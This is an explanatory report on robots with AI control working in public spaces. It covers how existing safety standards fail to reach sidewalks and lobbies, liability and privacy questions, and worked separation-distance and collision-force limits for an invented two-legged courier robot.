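# Robots in Public Space: Safety Rules, Liability and Privacy Outside the Factory

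## What changes when a robot leaves the factory

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a delivery robot or a humanoid. For most of their history, robots worked behind fences in factories, near people who knew how to behave around them. Robots with cameras, microphones and learned control software now also work on sidewalks and in shops, hospitals and lobbies. Most safety rules for machines developed around factories, and much of the legal uncertainty about public robots comes from applying those rules in places that nobody can close off.

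In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe embodied AI as combining the physical body of a classical industrial robot with the autonomy of a software agent, such as a chatbot that can carry out tasks. Classical industrial robots have little autonomy. A robot arm, for example, repeats the path that a programmer gave it. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, a way to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

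The control software has changed. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and words and outputs movements, much as a chatbot produces the next word of a sentence. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of an order to clean up a spill in the kitchen. An older robot would match the scene against a stored list, while a newer one interprets that particular room and plans its actions on the spot.

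### The machines and their numbers

Factories still take most of the world's new robots, excluding household machines such as robot vacuums. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's association, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, a year in which factories installed more than 600,000. It separately counts service robots, which do useful tasks for people or equipment. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that makers sold almost 250,000 of these for professional use in 2025, up 24%.

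Many of those machines never operate around the public. Nearly half of them move goods, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports that such transport robots were mainly used in 2024 for indoor work "without public traffic". Hospitality robots, the second-largest group, are more relevant here because most of them guide visitors, serve as information points or carry a screen for someone who is elsewhere.

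The most familiar outdoor robot is the sidewalk robot, a small driverless machine that travels among pedestrians, usually to deliver goods. Many US state laws call it a personal delivery device. Starship Technologies (2026), an Estonian-American company, reports more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day without active human supervision. In June 2026 the company announced plans to wind down its service on US university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots from them to grocery retailers. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, described the campuses as "closed, controlled environments" that had been the right place to start. Unlike a city street, a campus has one landowner and a fairly stable population.

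Fleet totals are a poor guide to how many robots a pedestrian might meet. The American company Serve Robotics (2026) has deployed more than 2,000 robots since 2021, but only 792 made deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026. Even that number includes indoor robots, because the company bought a maker of hospital robots earlier in the year.

The number of humanoids is growing faster, but sources disagree about how they are used. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at over 22,000. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100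 for the same months but assigns over 70% to industrial and commercial uses. Both breakdowns are unlikely to be right unless they define the categories differently, which they may. A humanoid that a shopping center rents to dance at an opening, for example, could count as entertainment or as commercial use, but the public safety concern is the same because the robot is in a crowd.

The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, while Counterpoint's growth forecast implies roughly 16,000 shipped that year. The figures differ because the federation left out humanoids under 140 cm, which sell well. It also noted that humanoids in current use often need a person to steer them from a distance, which is called teleoperation.

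Security robots are rarer. Cleanzine (2025), a trade newsletter that carried the federation's figures, reported sales of 3,100 search, rescue and security robots in 2024, three-quarters of them for security. Four-legged robots are also starting to deliver to homes. *Robot delivery dog dumps hot steaming packages on your doorstep* (Borrás, 2026) describes one whose makers hope it will replace gig couriers.

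Policymakers usually compare robots outside the factory to robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Barez thinks this comparison misleads them. Cars move through a mapped world of lanes, lights and fixed traffic laws, and their developers can test them through millions of hours of simulation, whereas a kitchen or a hospital room has no traffic code. A robotaxi is also a motor vehicle, so regulators can start from existing law on registration, insurance and road traffic. The car is the much harder case on physical force, though, because a two-ton car at 50 km/h carries nearly three thousand times the kinetic energy of a 60 kg robot at a brisk walk.

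### What a factory has and a sidewalk lacks

Barez describes industrial safety standards as resting on the premise that if engineers can map the path of a robot arm, they can limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. In a car plant, for example, a fence surrounds a welding arm, and opening the gate stops the arm. Where there is no fence, a laser scanner slows or stops the arm when someone crosses a set line on the floor. The people nearby are adults who have learned where the stop button is and how to lock the machine before reaching in. The engineers know what the arm lifts, how far it reaches and how fast it moves.

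Because the conditions in a factory hall are known, someone can assess the risks of that particular site before work starts. The written assessment covers what could hurt whom, how badly and how probably, and includes a measure against each danger. When the layout changes, they do it again. One employer directs everybody in the hall and can halt the line, and one labor inspectorate can enter, read the assessment and order changes.

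Real factories are less orderly than this. Contractors and agency workers come and go, some robot arms work beside people without a fence, and wheeled carts share the aisles with forklifts. But the public stays outside, and anyone who comes in gets instructions.

Organizers can recreate some factory conditions outdoors for a day. In 2026, a humanoid finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Barez writes that a pre-mapped track, a lane of its own and a support crew following behind made this possible.

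An ordinary sidewalk offers almost none of this. A city cannot fence it off without defeating its purpose, and a scanner that stopped the robot whenever a person came within two meters would leave it stuck at the first busy corner. The people there include toddlers, cyclists, blind pedestrians and the occasional teenager who tries to tip the robot over. The operator knows the robot's errand in advance but cannot be sure of the conditions along the way, since a route inspected in the morning may have scaffolding on it by noon. No single employer directs the people on the street, and no single inspectorate oversees the robot, the pavement and the passers-by together.

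Most of those passers-by are bystanders, people near the robot who didn't buy it and don't use it or work with it. Workers have had training and have an employer with legal duties, while customers have a contract and chose to have the robot come. Bystanders have signed nothing, know nothing about the machine and often cannot tell whose it is. Some may not even see it, like the passengers on a bus in Tallinn in October 2026. Up to nine of them were reportedly injured when their driver braked for a delivery robot (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*).

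Bystanders cannot rely on training or a contract to protect them from a robot, so their protection has to come from the machine's design and from rules that apply whether or not they have agreed to anything. Public robots are not necessarily especially dangerous, since pedestrians already share the pavement with dogs, bicycles and strollers without a risk assessment.

The same robots are moving outdoors and getting new control software, so the two changes are easy to confuse. A wheeled robot with a fixed program loses its fence when it goes outside, but engineers can still predict its responses fairly well. An arm controlled by a vision-language-action model in a locked factory cell keeps its fence but no longer follows a known path. A robot that runs such a model on a sidewalk has neither safeguard. Barez uses a kettle to show why losing the known path matters. The tilt, flow and trajectory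 are identical whether boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so an engineer who tests only the movement learns little about the harm.

### Four kinds of rule

Four bodies of rules bear on a robot in public, and they differ in whom they bind and when.

Product safety law binds the maker before the sale. In the EU, the maker of a machine must show, alone or with an outside body, that it meets legal safety requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Makers rely heavily on safety standards for this, which are voluntary technical documents from standards bodies that laws and courts often use to measure adequate safety. US law has no general requirement for robots to undergo such an assessment. Checks before sale can prevent even the first injury, but they require the maker to foresee where the robot will go and what it will do there. Perlo and colleagues argue that high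 autonomy and continuous learning strain existing testing methods. In May, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) described the safety standards for both domestic and industrial humanoids as works in progress.

Rules on using a robot in a particular place apply mainly to the operator, the business that puts the robot to work and decides where and when it runs. A city may cap the robot's speed or weight, require a permit or close certain streets to it, and a landlord may refuse to let it in. Such rules are often made only after a robot is already in use. The IEEE society's roundup describes a humanoid that reportedly flew from Las Vegas to Dallas in a passenger seat its owner had bought. Days later the airline, Southwest, barred human-like and animal-like robots from the cabin and from checked baggage, citing their batteries. In Nepal, two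 companies proposed to test a humanoid in the Everest region, but they found that no legal framework covered non-human climbers and had to wait while officials drafted one. Where no rule exists, whether a robot can go ahead depends on who controls the place.

Liability law determines who pays after harm. In many cases the injured person must prove that somebody was careless, but strict liability requires payment without that proof. EU product liability law depends on whether the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Barez identifies three parties who might have to pay when an AI-driven robot injures someone: the user who gave the command, the company that built the body and the firm that trained the model. The laws that seem to apply are untested in such cases, and Barez expects companies to put speed ahead of caution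 until regulators assign liability explicitly. That may underrate the courts, which have long applied general rules on carelessness to machines that no statute mentioned. However, a judgment comes only after an injury, and the injured person must first identify the right defendant.

Data protection law can apply even when a robot hurts nobody, because the robot may film everyone on the street as it completes its route. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. Perlo and colleagues point out that a security camera collects data from a fixed point, whereas a robot carries many sensors from place to place, and its recordings may help to train future models without the consent of the people in them. A factory owner can tell the staff about the cameras in the hall, but people on a sidewalk have little time to read a notice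 on the side of a passing robot.

### The courier

One robot will serve as the example from here on. It is invented, and so are the companies around it.

The robot is a two-legged courier that weighs 60 kg. A manufacturer outside the EU builds it, and a different company supplies the AI model that controls it. When the robot gets stuck, remote operators (people who steer or assist a robot from a distance) help it over a network link from a third country. A retailer sells the goods and pays a contractor to run the robot. The contractor, which decides where and when the robot walks, is the operator.

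This scenario is plausible for 2026. According to TechNode, Chinese makers ship more than 97% of the world's humanoids, so a European buyer will normally be buying a robot from outside the EU. The two-legged courier also has actively controlled stability, meaning that its balance depends on powered control. It may fall if someone cuts the power, whereas a welding arm would not topple.

The courier robot collects a parcel in the retailer's warehouse, walks through the shop and along the sidewalk, and delivers the parcel to the lobby of an apartment building. It makes this trip once in an EU city and once in a US city, with the same hardware, software and staff, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the law.

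Control of the ground changes twice along the courier's route. The retailer controls both the warehouse and the shop, but it invites the public only into the shop. The sidewalk belongs to the city or falls under its rules. The lobby is private, but residents, their children and their visitors use it, and the building's owner may have no agreement with the retailer or the contractor. Only the warehouse, which the courier leaves within the first few minutes of the trip, resembles what drafts from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, call an industrial environment, a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access.

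## Where robot safety standards stop applying

A robot safety standard has a scope clause, which lists the machines, uses and dangers the standard covers and those it leaves out. A manufacturer has to read this clause first, because the standard's requirements do not apply to a robot outside its scope. Most robot standards apply only inside the warehouse, so the clause matters most for the courier when it goes out the door.

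Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may build a robot that none of them covers. The manufacturer then has to decide for itself which dangers to guard against and how much protection is enough, and its customers have no common measure for checking the result.

### How a scope clause works

Machine safety standards come in three types. ISO 12100, a type-A standard, sets out principles for all machines. Type-B standards each cover one feature that many machines share, such as an emergency stop. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the other two types. If no type-C standard covers a robot, its manufacturer has only the type-A and type-B standards to work with. These require the manufacturer to consider whether the robot could fall on someone, but they include no fall test for a two-legged machine.

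The designer sets the machine's limits before looking for dangers. The draft revision of ISO 12100 lists limits of use, space and time. The limits of use start from the intended use. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes this as the purpose the manufacturer indicates. For the courier robot, it might be carrying parcels of up to 10 kg over paved ground.

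Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behavior. A shop assistant may load the courier with a 20 kg crate, or a child may hang from its arm. The manufacturer's risk analysis has to include such cases, and KAN wants standards to include them too. Which misuse is foreseeable depends on who is nearby. On a sidewalk it includes most things a young child might try, while in a factory it is typically a trained worker's shortcut, such as reaching past a guard to free a jammed part.

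The manufacturer has some control over which standard applies because it writes the statement of intended use. It could declare a humanoid fit for factories only. But if its advertisements show the robot walking through a shopping center, it can hardly claim that public use was unforeseeable.

Standards committees decide case by case which robots a standard covers. In the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*, Dayal (2021) describes a two-day meeting at which a task group finished deciding which robots on a list a planned service robot standard would cover.

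### Standards for places without the public

The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which got a new edition in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers its installation with tools and other machinery. Both parts exclude consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, Part 1 also excludes the dangers of the platform's movement, such as rolling over a worker's foot.

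In Part 1, ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that restricts public access, or where nobody would reasonably expect members of the public while the robot does its task. Its examples include factories, laboratories and warehouses. The introduction is stricter and describes workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. An unlocked hospital service corridor where nobody expects visitors could meet the definition but not fit the introduction's description.

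Wheeled carriers in warehouses come under ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (current edition 2023). It covers driverless trucks, including many sold as autonomous mobile robots. It also has an annex on preparing the floor and surroundings, because a truck's safety depends heavily on where it runs. It excludes remotely controlled trucks and the added dangers of public roads and public zones. For public zones, it refers to ISO 13482, the service robot standard.

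A draft revision that ISO registered in April 2026 keeps these exclusions. Such exclusions date back to at least 1997, when the European standard *Safety of industrial trucks* left out trucks in areas "open to persons unaware of the hazards", a phrase that fits bystanders.

A robot that has to balance fits none of these standards. In 2025 MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, explained why in a proposal for a new standard: ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

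The proposal led to the draft ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines with actively controlled stability, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in an industrial environment, which it defines as "a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access". A companion draft for mobile robots that stand without active balancing, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* (project 92460, now ISO/WD 26058-1), repeats the definition word for word. Both drafts exclude robots "when used in non-industrial environments", so a machine can fall out of scope when it moves from such a workplace into a public space.

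Neither standard was close to publication in mid-2026. ISO projects normally go from working draft to committee draft, enquiry draft and final draft. The standard on balancing robots was a committee draft under consultation, and its companion was still a working draft.

ISO/CD 25785-1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction are "solely under control of a driver or an operator", including by remote control. A humanoid that a person in another room steers at every step is therefore outside the draft, even in a factory. This exclusion could matter a good deal because many humanoids currently rely on teleoperation. The courier walks by itself and gets help only when it is stuck, so the draft covers it while it is in the warehouse.

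### ISO 13482 and the humanoid among strangers

A note in ISO/CD 25785-1 gives ISO 13482 as an example of where to find requirements for robots outside industry. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers "personal care robots", and it is debatable whether a retailer's delivery robot is one. The second edition would settle the question, because its draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers both personal and professional service robots, whether stationary, mobile or attached to a person's body.

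ISO began work on that edition in November 2021 and registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025, but had not published it as of June 2026. Unless it has done so since, the 2014 edition remains valid.

On paper, the draft suits a humanoid fairly well. It has separate clauses on instability while travelling, while carrying loads and after a collision. Other clauses cover autonomous decisions and making people aware that a robot is near. A footnote requires care when using standard figures, such as how fast people approach a machine, because they may not fit children or the elderly.

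The draft is harder to apply to strangers. The footnote is about the robot's intended users, and a child on the sidewalk isn't one. For most dangers, the draft calls first for a safe design, then for safeguards, and finally for warnings, instructions and other information. A bystander benefits from the design and the safeguards but will never see the manual. The draft also states that it has no requirements for taking part in road traffic, although a delivery robot has to cross streets to travel far.

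The revised scope of ISO 13482 includes a humanoid robot in a lobby, but it is less certain that meeting the standard would make a two-legged robot safe enough in a crowd.

### Standards for delivery robots and American service robots

The closest match for a sidewalk robot is *Part 2-2* (2025), a draft standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC 63281-2-2). It covers electric "autonomous cargo e-transporters" on public roads and in places such as malls, airports and the corridors of large buildings. Unlike the ISO draft on balancing robots, it also applies when a remote operator takes over completely.

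The IEC draft requires that people load and unload the cargo, a condition that a humanoid may not meet. A robot that sets the parcel down by itself does not qualify, unlike a six-wheeled box from which a customer lifts the groceries. The draft of ISO 13482 excludes the transporters that the IEC draft covers, so whether a robot has arms to handle its own cargo may determine which standard applies.

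IEC's *E-Transporters* shows the project moving toward a final draft in February 2026. The European version was due to be published on 18 August 2026, but IEC's *E-transporters* (2025) still lists it as unpublished. A related standard, IEC's *E-Transporters* (2024), is already in print. It describes how to test the mobility of cargo transporters in public spaces and expressly contains no safety requirements, so a company can use it to measure how well its robot gets around but not to show that the robot is safe.

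North America has a published standard that extends to public places. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), known as UL 3300, covers commercial service robots, indoors and outdoors, that keep running without help from trained people. It excludes robots that work "exclusively for industrial purposes" and material-handling robots for restricted environments. Because of the word "exclusively", a delivery robot that starts its trip in a warehouse should remain in scope. UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, offers certification to UL 3300 and ISO 13482. Its *Consumer and Commercial Robots* lists delivery robots and humanoids among the intended types.

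The courier's remote operators make it harder to say whether the robot runs without trained help. If they step in once a week, it plainly does, but if they free it at every second corner, a certifier might reasonably decide that it doesn't.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has added UL 3300 to the test standards it considers appropriate (Federal Register, 2025). This recognition covers only equipment that OSHA rules require an outside laboratory to certify before use at work. It does not require anyone to certify a robot before sending it down a public street.

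### What the IEEE study group found missing

In 2025 a study group at IEEE, a professional association of engineers, examined how well existing standards fit humanoid robots. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports gaps in classification, stability and interaction with people.

Classification comes first because a standard has to identify the machines it covers. The group found that "humanoid" does not work as a category. A definition that requires two legs and a head leaves out many of the robots on sale, while one that accepts any human-like feature covers almost everything. The group therefore recommends classifying all robots by what they can physically do, how they behave and what people use them for.

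One of its suggested scales covers movement and uses the support polygon, roughly the area enclosed by the robot's points of contact with the ground. A robot can stand still without falling as long as its center of mass is above this area. A robot on four wheels always meets this condition, so it stays upright when the power goes off, and the group puts it at level 1. Robots that need active control to stay upright are at level 2, and those that also step or jump, which changes the polygon, are at level 3. The courier belongs at level 3 because it walks, and its support polygon in the middle of a stride is the sole of one foot.

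The group calls stability the critical bottleneck. It found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without having to balance. The average humanoid in the data it used is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. After a serious failure, a humanoid may collapse onto a toddler, an elderly person or a pet. The group wants an accepted safety standard in place before humanoids work around the public or untrained people.

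The group also rated the physical risks of reception work as modest and was more concerned that visitors would trust the robot too much. Of the uses it compared, outdoor delivery had the most severe combination of risks, with rough ground, weather, unpredictable people and cyberattacks. For that use, the group asked for an expanded ISO 13482, tests of how robots cope with outdoor conditions, and a new ISO standard on how robots deal with roads.

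The scope clauses confirm that the gaps are real, though the group's call for more standards is unsurprising because its leader, Aaron Prather, works for ASTM International, which writes standards. Academic research has done little to fill the gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

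### China's standard system

In February 2026, China's industry ministry published a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI, a framework into which individual standards will fit. Robotics & Automation News lists its six parts: foundations, brain-like computing, limbs and components, whole systems, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework treats factories and homes as different applications of one kind of machine, so it is not limited to factories as the ISO drafts are.

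According to Robotics & Automation News, the safety part includes emergency stops, limits on force and a safe state for the robot to enter when something fails. A robot that loses its connection might freeze or slowly lower its arms. This works well for a machine on a wide base, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing while it stands still, so it needs power and working control software to remain in its safe state.

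Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry published a draft guideline in August calling for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with comments open until 23 September. The draft proposes identification codes for individual robots, a method for grading their capabilities, and assessments of their social impact. The only operating conditions Xinhua describes in any detail are industrial, so it is too early to say that China has a standard for humanoids on the street.

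A Chinese standard introduced in May 2025 grades humanoids from level 1, for simple programmed actions, to level 5, for full independence in any environment. Robotics & Automation News objects that autonomy is only part of the risk. A slow 10 kg companion robot and an industrial humanoid that can sprint at 15 km/h might both reach level 5, but a collision with the industrial robot would be far worse.

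### Whether to wait for evidence

There is a reasonable case for waiting to set detailed standards for public humanoids. Few of these robots have worked among strangers for long, so a limit set now on how often one may fall, for example, would be largely a guess. Designs are also still changing. The IEEE group counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, and a rule that suits today's models could exclude a safer one developed later. Early standards can also favor particular companies, since a committee may base requirements on technology that one country's firms have patented. ISO 10218 benefited from a long wait between editions, since the 2025 version draws on experience gained after the 2011 one.

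The main problem with waiting is that the robots are arriving anyway. The Chinese company Agibot went from its 5,000th humanoid to its 10,000th in three months, while the revision of ISO 13482 had been under way for more than four years by mid-2026. If committees start only once the evidence is complete, the standard could come several product generations late. Good evidence also depends on common tests, because one company may count a stumble as a fall and another may not.

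A middle course looks better than either extreme. ISO could issue provisional limits for balancing robots in public as a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard. This would give manufacturers a target now and leave room to correct the numbers. ISO did this in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, then moved most of the content into ISO 10218 in 2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2026), numbered ISO 18646-5, introduced common tests in July 2026 for how legged service robots walk. These tests measure performance and are not safety requirements, but they could give later committees comparable data.

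### The courier, stage by stage

The table shows which standards would cover the courier on its trip. ISO standards are available in both cities, while UL 3300 is a North American standard.

| Stage | Published standards | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | ISO 10218 for any arms, without the dangers of walking; UL 3300 in the US city | ISO/CD 25785-1 |
| Shop | ISO 13482:2014, if the courier counts as a personal care robot; UL 3300 in the US city | ISO 13482, second edition |
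| Sidewalk | As in the shop | ISO 13482, second edition, without road traffic; IEC 63281-2-2 if people load and unload the parcel |
| Lobby | As in the shop | ISO 13482, second edition; IEC 63281-2-2 on the same condition |

Robot standards are written for places like warehouses, but the ISO standard for balancing robots there is unfinished, so these robots are no better covered in a warehouse than in a lobby.

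Moving the same robot from a warehouse to a shop changes which ISO standard applies. The draft of ISO 13482 partly allows for this, since it covers robots with several intended uses if at least one is in scope. The manufacturer would then have to design the robot to satisfy both ISO 13482 and ISO/CD 25785-1. ISO is also working on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but *Robotics — Safety requirements* was only a working draft in April 2026. Opening hours also matter, because the shop would meet the drafts' definition of an industrial environment at night, when the doors are locked and only staff are inside, but not once a customer enters.

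The biggest gap in the standards for sidewalk robots is the street crossing. If the courier robot handles its own parcel, it falls outside the IEC draft. The draft of ISO 13482 covers it but has no requirements for traffic. In the US city, UL 3300 covers outdoor use, but the manufacturer would still have to check what that standard requires of a robot that steps off a curb.

The lobby is easier for a robot because it has a level floor and no cars. The second edition of ISO 13482 would also add requirements for robots that use elevators, which will matter when robots deliver to apartments on upper floors.

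## Keeping people safe without a fence: distance, contact force and stopping

A robot with no fence around it can protect people by keeping its distance, limiting the force of any contact, or stopping. Engineers developed these methods for robot arms that share a workshop with trained adults. A courier robot has to use them among strangers on a sidewalk, where each works less well.

Most of the numbers come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2016) restricts it to industrial robots but notes that its safety principles can be useful elsewhere. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the specification's contact limits moved unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. That edition also plays down the idea of a "collaborative robot" that is safe by design. Only an application,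 meaning a particular robot doing a particular job, can now qualify as collaborative.

Some companies still use a barrier. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes humanoids from the American maker Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto parts factory.

### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks how far away people are and stops before anyone can reach it while it is still moving. If it brakes evenly, the smallest safe distance S is:

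S = vₕ(T + B) + vᵣT + ½vᵣB + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. T is the reaction time before braking starts, and B is the braking time. The person keeps walking during both. The robot travels at full speed during T and averages half that speed during B. C allows for an arm that reaches into the danger area before the sensor registers it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

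If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the courier robot moves at 1.4 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and takes another 0.5 seconds to brake to a stop. In those 0.7 seconds the person covers 1.12 m and the robot 0.63 m, so the separation distance S is 1.75 m before adding the margins C and Z.

A sidewalk 2 m wide does not have that much room. If the courier and a pedestrian are each 50 cm wide and keep to opposite edges, the gap between them is 1 m. A courier that followed the formula would therefore stop for everyone it met. Each oncoming pedestrian would delay it by nearly two seconds, about 0.7 seconds to brake and 1.1 seconds for the person to get 1.75 m past. If somebody came by every two seconds, the courier would hardly move.

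Slowing down early works better. At 0.5 m/s, braking at the same rate, the robot stops in under 0.2 seconds and the distance shrinks to about 0.75 m. It could creep past the pedestrian if the margins added up to no more than 25 cm. A wheeled robot might manage this, but a two-legged one may not, because it has to put its raised foot down before it can stand still.

Any delay before braking also increases the distance needed, by 30 cm for every tenth of a second at the original speeds. This matters when the stop command arrives by radio, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes as workable, subject to tests of lost data. The robot should receive regular messages, and it stops if none arrives within a set time. A timeout of half a second would add 1.5 m to the distance.

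The assumed walking speed is also too low for some people. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance increases from 1.75 m to about 2.7 m.

A balancing robot needs even more room because it can fall over. Only as an illustration, Prather and Keller's study group describes a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. For the average humanoid in its data, that circle would be more than 3 m across, wider than the sidewalk. When someone entered the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and hold a pose that would make it fall away from the person if it lost power. On a busy sidewalk, it may have no safe direction to fall, because there may be people on both sides, or a person on one side and traffic on the other.

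ISO 4448-1, a technical report on mobile robots in public areas, takes a simpler approach. According to Prather and Keller, it introduces a "shy distance", a minimum gap that the robot should try to keep from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders". A city inspector could check a fixed gap with a tape measure, and a short one would let the robot pass people without stopping. But a gap that short would not guarantee that the robot could stop in time if someone stepped sideways, so a robot that relies on it also has to be safe to bump into.

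### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision does not hurt. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a model that treats the robot and the body part it hits as two masses, and the soft tissue between them as a spring.

Before the impact only the robot is moving. The spring then compresses until the robot and the body part have the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Because momentum stays constant, the kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before impact. The symbol μ stands for the reduced mass, which is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. The lost energy is now in the spring, and a spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives:

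v = F / √(μk)

If F is the highest permitted force, v is the highest permitted speed. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg for the chest. The 140 N limit applies to slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limit to 280 N.

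A 60 kg robot and a 40 kg body part have a reduced mass of 24 kg, so the courier's speed limit is 0.36 m/s, about a quarter of its walking pace. At 1.4 m/s, the force would be about 1,080 N, nearly four times the force limit. The table gives speed limits for other cases, calculated with the same formula.

| Contact with an adult's chest | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| 60 kg robot, person free to move back | 0.36 m/s |
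| 60 kg robot, person pinned against a wall | 0.11 m/s |
| 20 kg robot, person free to move back | 0.48 m/s |
| 10 kg robot, person free to move back | 0.63 m/s |
| 1.7 kg robot, person free to move back | 1.4 m/s |

Contact force falls only slowly as the robot gets lighter. To hit someone at 1.4 m/s and stay within the limit, the robot would have to weigh less than a typical laptop bag. Padding would also help, but at that speed a springy cover on the 60 kg courier would have to compress by about 16 cm.

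These figures assume that the person is standing still, but v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. In a head-on collision with someone walking at 1.6 m/s, the calculated force rises to about 2,300 N. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person ran into it while it was standing still. By the formula, the force also exceeds the limit when a pedestrian walks into a parked courier robot or a lamppost.

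The figures also assume that the person can move back. For someone pinned against a wall, the table uses the 140 N limit and treats the body as immovable. This could realistically happen on a sidewalk, where a robot could pin someone against a shopfront or parked car.

The right mass to use for the robot is uncertain. For a robot arm, the specification uses half the moving mass plus the load. Applied to the courier without a parcel, that rule gives 30 kg and a speed limit of 0.43 m/s. But the courier's whole body moves when it walks, so 60 kg is the more cautious choice.

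The calculation covers only blunt contact. The specification also limits pressure, because a force that is harmless when spread across a flat panel can hurt when it comes from the corner of a parcel. An application fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

Prather and Keller's group makes the more basic objection that the method is for people who deliberately work with a robot and generally doesn't cover chance contact with bystanders. The group adds that nobody knows what the contact limits for humanoids should be. The 0.36 m/s figure is therefore a benchmark for the courier, but no standard sets it as a limit.

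### Whose pain set the limits

The force limits come partly from a University of Mainz pain study described by Zanella and colleagues. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Other values were based on weaker evidence. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces the earlier limits to literature searches and estimated factors. According to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, most of the values in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional.

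Behrens and Pliske report three later studies meant to replace those values. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum at volunteers a little faster each time until it caused slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense up before the blow. Doctors ruled out testing the neck muscles because the risk of injury was too high. The studies produced about 29,000 individual results.

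The new data still fit a workshop better than a street. The researchers excluded people past working age, and neither they nor the Mainz team tested children. The pendulum could not swing faster than 1.25 m/s and weighed about 6 or 16 kg, so even the heavier version had little more than a quarter of the courier's mass. The new limits also need new stiffness values. Fraunhofer IFF, the German institute that ran the tests, warned that using the new limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers.

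Putting a 15 kg child's weight into the formula without a child's pain limit perversely raises the permitted speed from 0.36 to 0.51 m/s, because a light body gives way more easily. In practice the child would probably fall over. Under DGUV's guidance, a robot must not knock the operator over, and the layout should rule out contact with the head. The guidance excludes service robots, but both rules make sense on a sidewalk, where a toddler's head may be level with the courier's hands.

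The present limit, which marks the onset of pain, is the safer choice in public until reliable thresholds for mild injury exist for children and frail people, even though a robot that observes it will be slow. Zanella and colleagues note that reliable mild-injury thresholds are largely missing, because the data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. There is still a case for a less strict limit in public, because pain comes before injury and a pedestrian might be bumped once a year, while a worker may be bumped many times in a shift. People on crowded sidewalks also jostle each other without lasting harm.

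### Why cutting the power can cause a fall

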